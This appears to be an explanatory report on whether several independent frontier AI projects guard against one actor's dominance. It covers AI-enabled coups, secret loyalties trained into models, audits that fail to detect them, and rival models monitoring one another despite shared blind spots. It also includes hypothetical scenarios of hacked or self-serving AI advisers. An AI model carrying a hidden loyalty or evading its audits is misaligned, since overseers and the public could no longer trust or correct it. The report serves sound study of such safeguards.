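# Keeping several independent frontier AI projects as a safeguard against domination by one

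## What does it mean to keep several frontier AI projects independent?

A frontier AI project is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Several exist in December 2026, mostly American companies and a few Chinese ones. Keeping several in existence and separate is one proposed safeguard against single-actor dominance. Such dominance would mean that one person, company, government or merged project holds AI so far ahead that nobody else can effectively resist that actor. Pluralism here means having several frontier projects of comparable capability that are not under common control. The opposite policy, centralisation, would merge frontier training into one project.

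### Why sole control might escape outside limits

Leaders have always needed other people to exercise power. A president needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policy, and a chief executive needs staff. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Soldiers, officials and staff can refuse, resign, leak or join a rival, and a leader who knows this has a reason for restraint. AI that could do their work would remove the need to persuade them.

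Two groups would lose their power over a leader in this way. One is the inner circle of generals, intelligence chiefs, senior officials or board members who could mount a coup or force a resignation. The other is the population at large, which has kept a stake in its institutions because they needed its labour, spending and military service. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, treat both losses as ways power could become entrenched. They call a case "extreme" only when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people, and nobody can afterwards meaningfully contest or reverse the result.

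For automation to produce such an outcome, one actor's AI would have to be much better than everyone else's. If many organisations had equally good AI, each could use it to resist the others. 80,000 Hours describe one way such a gap could arise, in which the first project to automate AI research might use its systems to build better ones and so increase its lead. They also allow that the process might stall or that competitors might catch up. No one has yet gained this kind of dominance through AI, and the world today is far from it. No country earns more than a quarter of world output, no company earns as much as 1%, and coups almost never happen in mature democracies. The case for a safeguard rests on how bad the outcome would be and how hard it would be to undo.

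Pluralism is a hedge against that outcome. It has drawbacks now but offers protection if one actor turns out to be dangerous. That actor might be a company whose leaders want power, a government that turns on its citizens, or a project that loses control of its own system through misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Pluralism's appeal is that nobody has to know in advance which actor will be dangerous. Unlike fire insurance, which does not make fires more likely, pluralism can also add risk, since more projects may mean more pressure to hurry and more places from which to steal a model.

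### Five lines of independence

A useful test of independence is whether any one person or office could stop, steer or corrupt several projects at once. That could happen through at least five kinds of link: ownership, leadership, computing supply, government control and technical lineage. Counting companies is not enough, because ten companies with one owner would amount to one actor, and ten that all relied on one supplier might stop on the same day.

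Some AI companies already own shares in their rivals. Google trains its own frontier models and also owns a large part of Anthropic, a direct competitor. Shortly before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic projected that Google would hold 13.7% of the company after the sale and Amazon 14.7% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). A contract caps Google's share at 15% (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". A company with billions of dollars invested in a rival has some reason to want that rival to do well, and perhaps less reason to expose its faults.

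Owning shares in a project does not always bring control over it, however. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees Anthropic intends to have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board of directors. Google therefore has much less say over Anthropic than the size of its holding suggests. But keeping projects separate does not spread power within each one, as the co-founders' majority shows.

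The projects are least independent in their computing supply. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, which trains the competing Grok models, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. The deal covers more than 220,000 chips, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). Either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which cites CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus. A competitor could therefore withdraw a large block of Anthropic's capacity within about three months, although Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic.

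Frontier AI projects also rely on a few suppliers for chips and computing capacity. Stead and Hobbs estimate that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A supplier in this position could halt several projects at once, but it could less easily dictate what they build, so shared supply is a different kind of weakness from shared ownership or leadership.

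Regulation is different from government control. A regulator that sets the same rules for five companies still leaves five projects, each with its own models and plans. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to bring in outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. That arrangement does not merge them. One White House task force met all six, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies would start to lose their independence if such an office could decide what each one trains, or could claim first use of every new model, because one president could then direct them all.

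Technical lineage concerns where a model comes from. A developer can take another organisation's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and train them further. For example, according to the headlines in AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*, the American company Cognition announced a coding model that it had trained on top of a model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights for others to download. Although Cognition has its own managers and business, a flaw hidden in Moonshot's model could survive in Cognition's. The worst such flaw would be a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve one person or group. If two companies' models share an ancestor, both models might carry it, and using one to inspect the other might reveal nothing.

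All five are matters of degree, and their importance depends on which actor one fears. Five companies with separate owners might do a good deal to restrain an ambitious chief executive at one of them, but they would do little to restrain a president who could command them all.

### The frontier projects of December 2026

By a broad count, five American and three Chinese companies are at or near the frontier. The American companies are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI, the maker of Grok. The Chinese companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Nvidia joined the White House accord alongside the five American companies, but it mainly supplies chips.

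No single ranking yields exactly this list, and the membership changes within months. In March 2026, the top tier of a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers consisted of Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but not Meta or Moonshot, according to Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford's AI institute. Meta and Moonshot then released models in July that Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counts as frontier launches. By August, SpaceX and Meta had returned to the leading group after a long spell in the second tier, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* places models that Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek released in October and November close together.

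Some observers count far fewer frontier projects. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI at the end of November. Whether the world has two frontier projects or eight depends on how close to the leader a project must be to count as comparable. For a safeguard, the relevant standard is whether the project could resist the leader, and a company can sell a very good product without meeting it.

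### The alternative of a single merged project

One of the most detailed proposals to merge frontier development is the "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" that Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, describes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). It would bring together the American government, the leading Western companies and allied democracies, including Britain, EU members, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States led, allies shared the cost and a private contractor did much of the work. A large part of his motive is financial, since he expected the computing clusters for frontier training to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could risk.

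The partnership would grow in stages. Governments would first agree on a pilot and order the next generation of AI chips in advance. The pilot would train one frontier model under strict testing and security. If it went well, the partners would pay for a larger cluster and a larger model, and then merge the remaining private and national projects into the partnership. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps at some point to nobody else. Companies outside would get each generation only after the partnership had moved on to the next. Belfield does not propose banning anyone from training. A company could join, train smaller models, or build on the partnership's models. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would take the field "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

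He compares a private, a national and an allied project on seven properties. The allied project ranks first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse. It ranks second to the national project on security and last on feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, and he does not claim that they settle the debate. The comparison ranks kinds of project, so it does not count any protection that pluralism might provide by having four private companies watch one another.

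Belfield proposes checks inside the project. Allies and companies would have to share information with one another, which would make a secret or reckless decision harder, and he wants Congress and the courts to scrutinize the project closely. The American government would probably still make the final decisions, but the other partners could object or withdraw. Withdrawal is a serious threat while the project needs Dutch machinery, Taiwanese chips and allied money, but less so once the project has systems that can replace much of what the allies provide.

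Critics of merging worry about that later stage. 80,000 Hours illustrate it with an invented story in which the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. The leading company takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers, and within a few years those advisers steer every major decision in the company's favor. The story shows how a council's formal checks could stay in place but stop working, though as fiction it isn't evidence of how likely that is.

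Several companies can also sell frontier AI without being independent projects. Belfield suggests that the partnership could pass its trained model to licensed firms in each member country, which would adapt it and sell access. Customers would then have several companies to choose from, but those companies would share a technical lineage, since they would all sell versions of the same model, and none would have the computing supply to train a successor.

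### How the debate reached the question of one Western project

Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which contrasts a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, with a "multipolar" outcome in which several powers persist. Bostrom used "singleton" as a neutral term that could describe a democratic world government as easily as a tyranny. He also thought a multipolar world had grave problems of its own, because competition can force everyone into choices that nobody wants.

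The question became a practical one around the same time. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly as a counterweight to Google, which had bought the British AI company DeepMind the year before. In an email to Musk that May, which later came out in litigation, Altman argued that if someone was going to build such AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and other researchers left OpenAI to build Anthropic, a rival with a focus on safety. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* recounts this history.

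By 2024 some plans for governing AI favoured merging the Western projects instead. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a rough research note published by Forethought in December 2024. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. They first conclude that it is "very unclear" whether merging would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably be bad on balance, because it would concentrate power.

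They reach that guess by asking what would change if several Western projects became one. This could affect the chance of AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems end up in control instead of people.

| What would change | Likely effect of merging, according to Forethought | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western projects | Less, though perhaps not much less | Risk of AI takeover |
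| Racing between the US and China | Unclear | Risk of AI takeover, and which country reaches AGI first |
| Concentration of power | Greater, by an amount that depends on the project's design | Risk of a coup or lasting dictatorship |
| Protection of model weights from theft | Unclear | Spread of dangerous technology, and the size of the American lead |

Only two of the four rows clearly favour one side, and they favour opposite sides, so the verdict depends on how much weight each risk deserves. Forethought put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many in the field do, and Hadshar and Davidson say they have not modelled the trade-off. Someone who starts from a much higher figure and thinks a merger would slow the race could accept every row of the table and still favour merging. Hadshar and Davidson also say they could be wrong about security, since it might be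 possible to protect one project but not several.

They are more confident that the choice between one project and several matters much less than how well either arrangement is governed. A single project could be an unchecked monopoly or an accountable institution, and several projects could operate under good rules or useless ones. Someone who accepts this has reason to work on measures that help in both cases, such as tests for secret loyalties, before choosing between them.

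Most of the debate concerns American companies and their allies, and Belfield excludes China from his proposed partnership because of the risk of espionage. But if every American developer merged, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba would remain independent and would limit what the merged project could do to the rest of the world. They would do much less to protect Americans from domination at home, because they operate under a different government and have no standing in American politics. Likewise, Anthropic and Google would do much less to protect Chinese citizens from domination within China. Belfield's partnership would make Chinese projects a weaker check even outside the United States, because it would extend the restrictions that keep the most advanced chips out of China and so hold those projects back from the frontier.

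## How could rival projects stop one from dominating?

How much rivals can do depends on how someone would try to take power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three factors that would make a coup easier if AI surpassed top human experts at weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion. The first is AI that openly obeys a single leader, such as robot soldiers that put a president's orders above the law. The second is AI with secret loyalties, and the third is exclusive access, where a few people control capabilities that nobody else can match.

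These factors can build on one another. A chief executive whose AI staff openly obey him could order them to plant a secret loyalty in the next generation of models. Those models could plant it in their successors, and the army might eventually buy a model that carries it. If he also had exclusive access to the best AI, outsiders might have no way to find out.

Rival projects can help most against exclusive access, because a capability that several projects have is no longer exclusive. They can help somewhat against secret loyalties, but very little against a head of government whom the AI openly obeys. Rivals could help in five main ways, some of which require them to be much closer to the leading project than others do.

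### Exposing misconduct

A rival project has the expertise to recognise misconduct and a motive to expose it. If it proved that a competitor's model secretly served that company's chief executive, the company would lose customers. With only one project, perhaps nobody outside it would have the expertise. Forethought argued that the project could not reliably examine itself either, because the AI systems doing the examining might have the same secret loyalty.

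Examiners also need more access than a public model gives them. Anyone can pay to question a competitor's public model, but Forethought wanted auditors who search for secret loyalties to see the model's internal workings, its training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. Companies have commercial reasons to keep all of this from a competitor. An independent auditor could hold the access instead and borrow methods from several rivals. Even then, the most important model to examine might be one that the company uses only internally, to build later models.

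The examining project can probably do its work even if it is somewhat behind the project it examines. It has to understand how someone could plant a loyalty in a model, and it needs AI good enough to look for one. A large gap would be a problem, because a much more capable model might recognise the tests and behave well until they were over.

#### How much extra examiners add

Suppose a model has a secret loyalty and each examiner has a 30% chance of finding it. If three examiners work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 66%. With ten independent examiners, that chance rises to about 97%.

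The 30% is only an assumption, but experiments have produced similar figures. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. They then had an AI investigator examine each model and make ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many pieces of text for the target to continue. But some of these behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, and a loyalty designed to appear only rarely would probably be harder to find.

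The assumption of independence is shakier. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models tended to get the same questions wrong. Kohli used a standard formula to work out how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth:

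k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli measured it at 0.39, so nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, three examiners would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent examiners, and their chance of finding the loyalty would be 1 − 0.7^1.7, or about 45%.

This conversion is rough, since comparing sentences is a different task from searching for a hidden loyalty. A simpler assumption gives nearly the same result. Suppose half of all secret loyalties are undetectable with existing tools, and each examiner independently finds 60% of the rest. Each examiner would still find 30% of all secret loyalties, but three together would find only 47%, and even a hundred could not find more than 50%.

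| Three examiners, each with a 30% chance when given access | Chance that at least one finds the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Independent of one another, all with access | 66% |
| Independent, but only two have access | 51% |
| No tool can detect half of all loyalties | 47% |
| Errors as correlated as those of Kohli's judges | About 45% |
| Identical blind spots, or only one has access | 30% |

Models from competing companies seem to share many weaknesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 forecasting questions, although good forecasters will also be wrong together when events surprise everyone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also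 found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This is discouraging for a safeguard that relies on frontier projects, because their models are the most capable.

Choosing an examiner from a different developer may help less than expected. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had 15 models with downloadable weights judge whether simple claims were true, then compared the models in pairs. Pairs from different model families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). Yet both models accepted the same false claim in 8.9% of cases for mixed pairs and 9.8% for same-family pairs, and under a second way of reading the models' judgements, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. This is because the overlap depends partly on how often each model is wrong. A good examiner from the same family may therefore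 be more useful than a mediocre one from a different family.

Giving examiners better access could help more than adding another examiner. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that outside testing almost never exposed a planted loyalty when the testers did not know whom it served, whereas a check of the training data identified the tampered examples. If examiners can see only the finished model, the 30% may be far too high, and tripling a near-zero chance of detection would still leave it very low.

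More examiners also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly accuses an innocent model 5% of the time, three independent examiners will produce at least one false accusation 14% of the time. Rivals benefit from accusations whether or not they are true, and a guilty company will point this out. A neutral party that the public trusts must therefore be able to confirm a rival's claims.

### Selling the best models

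Competition also gives each project a reason to sell its best models soon and at a reasonable price, since customers may otherwise buy from a rival. The buyers then have strong AI of their own. Cotton-Barratt argues in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (2024) that this would make the rest of the world harder to exploit. Forethought made a similar case in its 2024 note on a single Western project, and warned that with one project most people might lose access to capabilities that could transform their lives.

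Several companies might prefer to sell weak models at high prices and keep the strong ones, but any one of them could then win customers by offering a better model. This only requires companies to want revenue, so it can work even if nobody detects wrongdoing or intends competition as a safeguard.

Even so, the leader can hold back its best model, because competition only forces it to sell something better than the nearest rival's. A company one year ahead could sell last year's model, still win most of the customers, and keep a year's advantage. Outsiders can therefore count on models roughly as good as the second-best project could offer, and how much this protects them depends on how far behind that project is.

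Companies will probably not sell some capabilities at all. They have safety reasons not to offer the public expert weapons design or unrestricted hacking, which are among the capabilities that would help most in a coup. Companies also use new models internally for months before releasing them. Forethought pointed out that once AI speeds up AI research, a delay of a few months could mean an enormous gap in capability. It therefore recommended that projects give vetted outsiders, such as auditors and several branches of government, monitored access to dangerous capabilities. This would require rules or contracts, because market competition alone would not produce it.

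### Having somewhere else to go

If there are several projects, a customer who distrusts one can threaten to switch to another. Cotton-Barratt suggests that the rest of the world could use this bargaining power to demand strong evidence that AI systems are not secretly loyal to their developers. For example, a government could refuse to renew a contract until auditors had seen the training data, but it could hardly do so if no other company could supply AI to its tax office or hospitals.

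Customers have to be able to switch to a rival in practice. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), which deals with human rights in the European Union, argues that having another product on the market does not by itself give people a way out. A ministry that has spent years building its records and software around one company's models might need longer to switch than a dispute with that company would last. Its officials also need to know enough about what the company is doing to have a reason to leave.

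A rival can be well behind the leader and still give customers an alternative. A year-old model might be good enough to run a tax office. But a bank that needs protection from the newest hacking tools would have fewer alternatives, and so less bargaining power.

Rival projects also give staff bargaining power. A researcher who objects to what her employer is doing can resign more easily if another frontier project will hire her, and an employer who knows this may listen. This power fades as AI takes over the research, and researchers will have very little of it once no project needs them. Customers and governments may keep their bargaining power longer, provided the projects still want their money or need their permission.

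### Defending against a hostile project's AI

If one project's AI attacked the computers of a government or a competitor, defenders could use another project's AI to find and repair the weaknesses it was exploiting. The defenders might be other AI companies, security firms or the government itself. Forethought suggested that systems from several projects could monitor one another wherever the stakes are high, which would limit the harm that one project's secretly loyal AI could do. For example, a bank might let one company's model approve transfers and another's watch for suspicious ones, though any blind spots the two models shared would make this less effective.

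This demands more of a rival than exposure or bargaining does. The defenders need AI about as capable as the attacker's at the time of the attack, and they need to run enough copies of it. Forethought estimated that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of an AI system that was as efficient as the human brain. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar suggested imagining that some companies suddenly have ten or a hundred times as many workers. A rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the computing capacity would face ten times as many AI workers as it had, and might lose.

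Defenders also have to know that an attack is under way and have legal authority to respond. A private company can protect its own systems and sell protection to others, but it cannot lawfully send robots to stop another company's private army. The state must do that, using AI it has already bought and learned to use.

Rival projects with comparable AI might also deter an attack that they could not fully defeat. Someone planning to seize power would have to expect others to get competent advice, notice the plan and organise against it. But this effect is hard to measure, and it could vanish if one project moved too quickly for the others to react.

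### Buying military AI from several suppliers

An army that bought all its autonomous weapons from one company would be exposed to any loyalty hidden in that company's AI. Forethought proposed a "balance of production", in which the army buys from enough suppliers that no single one could carry out a coup with the weapons it provided. They added that the underlying AI must also come from several frontier projects, because if all the suppliers used one project's AI to design and pilot their weapons, that project could corrupt every weapon at once.

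The size of each supplier's share matters because dividing an army's weapons among more suppliers makes it less likely that all of them are compromised but more likely that some are. Suppose each supplier's weapons have an independent 10% chance of containing a secret loyalty. An army with one supplier has a 10% chance of being entirely compromised. With three equal suppliers, the chance that all are compromised falls to 0.1%, and the chance that at least two are is 2.8%, but the chance that at least one is rises to 27%.

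Dividing the order for weapons among three makers would make a coup more likely if a third of the weapons were enough to take over the country. This is a realistic worry. Forethought noted that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept everyone else from intervening. The safeguard works only if the remaining two thirds can intervene quickly and do not all have the same security flaw. Forethought also recommended a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

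How close the suppliers must be in quality depends on what the army will accept. Generals who expect a war may not want to equip a third of their forces with inferior machines. In a hypothetical scenario from Forethought, the armed forces can choose from several AI advisers, but nearly everyone uses the best one. Some officers hack into it and use it to tell the whole military that their coup already has broad support.

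### A head of government who commands every supplier

These safeguards do little against a president or prime minister whom the AI openly obeys. Suppose a country buys robot soldiers from five independent companies, none of which has built in a secret loyalty. The government asks for soldiers that follow both the law and the commander-in-chief, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. If the president orders the robots to close the legislature, those from all five companies might comply. Rivals would have no secret loyalty to expose, and the president would already command the country's defences.

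Having several suppliers might even make it easier for someone to get soldiers that obey him personally. If one company refused to build them, he could take the contract to one that would, just as an honest customer could leave a bad supplier. To stop him, every capable supplier would have to refuse, and each would be under pressure to give in before its competitors did.

To prevent a coup using military AI, rules about which orders AI systems obey and who can command them matter more than the number of companies. Forethought recommended that AI systems follow the law and refuse illegal orders. No single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, so large operations should need the agreement of several officials and perhaps allow a court to object. Five suppliers can support such rules if they all write them into their contracts, which a government can't change on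 its own, but a single supplier could do the same.

Several projects may still slow such a leader down. In its note on a single Western project, Forethought observed that there is only one president, with limited time and staff, and that the government would probably become more closely entangled with one project than with each of several. While the leader still needs the companies' cooperation, having more of them also means he has more boards and executives to win over or replace.

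Rивals also don't change who holds power inside each project. Exclusive access can arise within a company if its chief executive uses the strongest models without monitoring while the staff get weaker ones or lose their jobs to AI. A competitor of similar strength limits what that executive could do to the rest of the world, but it can't give the company's employees or board any more say. The coups report therefore still describes a serious risk when several companies are equally capable, though a significantly higher one when there is only one.

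### Could one well-designed project do the same job?

Supporters of a merger can reply that a single project could provide many of these benefits. It could license its models to many companies that compete to sell access, and its founding law could forbid it to lobby, buy advertisements or invest in the media. Legislators, courts and allied governments could oversee it.

Forethought accepts that these measures would help but thinks them less robust than real competition, because a lone project would maintain them as a matter of policy. Competing companies have to sell good products to survive, and one that stops selling its best models loses business to its rivals. If a single project cut off its licensed sellers, it would lose some income, but nobody else could serve their customers. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar criticism of licensing, since whoever decides which companies get a licence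 would control them all. 80,000 Hours also warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient.

A single project could train its models to refuse unlawful orders from anyone, but the people who trained them could later retrain them to obey. With no rival project, nobody outside would have a comparable model to turn to. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, rejects such training as a substitute for distributed power. It argues that the United States has relied on checks and balances because its presidents were not all saints, and that no party, including the AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence.

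Cotton-Barratt adds that a dominant AI project could corrupt even people who want to use it for good, like the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. Cotton-Barratt thinks most people behave well partly because others reward good behavior and punish bad behavior. Because faking good motives all the time is tiring and risky, those pressures also shape what people really want. Someone with enough power escapes them, hears less criticism, and may come to excuse things that would once have seemed wrong. If there were several projects, the others could punish one that behaved badly, along with any that failed to join in the punishment. If this is right, an honest founding director is weak reassurance about a single project, because the job may change the director or attract a worse successor. Cotton-Barratt deliberately argues only one side in the essay, and allows that a single project might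 still be the best choice available.

Forethought's argument about policy also applies to pluralism, though. Several projects can exist only while the government allows them to. A legislature could order a merger, or a president could direct all the new chips to one project. But pluralism would be harder to undo than oversight within a single project. One private decision might be enough to abolish an oversight committee, whereas absorbing four large companies would be public and slow, and would give their wealthy owners a reason to go to court.

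Checks can be useful even if they can be removed. As Forethought points out, many people who might seize power are opportunists who would take an easy chance but would not spend years creating one. A rule that such a person could eventually remove may still stop him, because removing it takes effort and alerts others. This is a reason to have strong internal checks whether there is one project or several. If there are several, a competitor might also notice the checks being removed.

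### If rivals collude

All five ways of helping depend on the projects acting as rivals, but they might instead agree to leave one another alone. Cotton-Barratt concludes that having several projects could ease much of the concern about one dominating, but that they might collude, and that even three would together hold a great deal of power.

An agreement among four companies to withhold their best models from the public would be hard to keep, because any one of them could make a fortune by breaking it. An understanding to keep quiet about one another's misconduct would be easier to keep. Each company would have something to lose from a round of accusations, and an outsider could hardly tell deliberate silence from a failure to find anything. Companies that own shares in one another, or depend on one another for computing capacity, have further reasons to stay quiet. Having more projects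 helps, since a single honest one can expose the others if it has the evidence.

Rivals could also divide power without meeting to plan it. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that an organisation with very capable AI might give others what they wanted in return for freedom to act as it liked. One company might take the military contracts, another the media and a third the civil service, each leaving the others' territory alone. In the milder futures she described, quite a broad set of organisations ends up in charge and elections hardly affect what happens. No single actor dominates, and the projects may still restrain one another, but the public has lost its say unless it has kept some power of its own through courts, legislatures and AI that answers to neither the companies nor the head of government.

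## What have rival AI companies done so far when power was at stake?

The fullest evidence comes from a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for two purposes, and the government tried to cut the company off from federal business. At about the same time, OpenAI, Google and xAI had to decide whether to accept terms that Anthropic had rejected. Smaller episodes since 2023 give some evidence of whether rivals examine one another and support one another under pressure.

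### The dispute over military use of Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The following summer the Department of Defense gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Until February 2026 Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

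The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship between Anthropic and the Defense Department broke down. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

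Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic thought a promise to obey the law would not be enough on surveillance, because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its written limits on both uses and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

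#### What the government did in return

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February and told him that the department "had many other vendors to choose from." He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, a label Congress created to keep out suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. He also threatened to do nearly the opposite, by declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

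Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The formal letter that followed was much narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

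By then, agencies including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs were cutting off access. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and over a hundred business customers contacted the company to express concern. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

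The government's main argument was that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. The judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic could access a model once the military had it, and noted that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the operation. Thayer (2026) defended the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses.

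#### Whether competitors supplied what Anthropic withheld

Competitors gave the government the permission it wanted, though OpenAI attached conditions. Axios reported in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) that a senior official had predicted this a week before the deadline, but that other people close to the talks were less sure.

| Company | Date of agreement on classified use | What it permitted | Limits it kept or stated |
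|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | By 23 February, before the ultimatum | "All lawful use" | Axios reported none |
| OpenAI | 27 February, after the government's announcements | "All lawful purposes" | Three "red lines", its own safety systems, and use through the cloud only |
| Google | 27 April | "Any lawful government purpose" | A stated view that surveillance and weapons need human oversight |

OpenAI's case is the hardest to judge. OpenAI ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the two uses Anthropic had refused to allow, and added a third limit on high-stakes automated decisions. Tech Policy Press called it perplexing that the government had accepted from OpenAI what seemed to be the same demands that made Anthropic's deal fail.

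The wording of OpenAI's contract explains some of this. It bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause doesn't apply where none of them requires it. Anthropic wanted to exclude such weapons even where they were lawful. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the department could not loosen the limits later by changing its own rules.

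The original contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that OpenAI's account of the protections was "misleading at best". On 2 March, three days after signing, OpenAI announced new wording that barred intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance using personal data the government had bought from companies. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. These changes brought OpenAI closer to Anthropic's position, although words like "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave it open to dispute whether the ban covers data collected by accident.

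OpenAI may also have kept more practical control than Anthropic had. It runs its own safety systems on the models the military uses, and its staff with security clearances work alongside the government. Anthropic had stricter terms but could not check whether anyone followed them. OpenAI gave the department broader permission but kept some ability to notice misuse, so it is too simple to say that OpenAI just sold what Anthropic would not.

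Google signed a classified deal with the Pentagon even though nearly 600 employees asked its chief executive to reject it, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. A similar protest in 2018 had made Google give up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, but this time its leadership kept the deal, as Fortune (2026) reported. Maven continued without Google, and the data company Palantir later ran Claude in its own Maven system. Google did leave a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms in 2026 after an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

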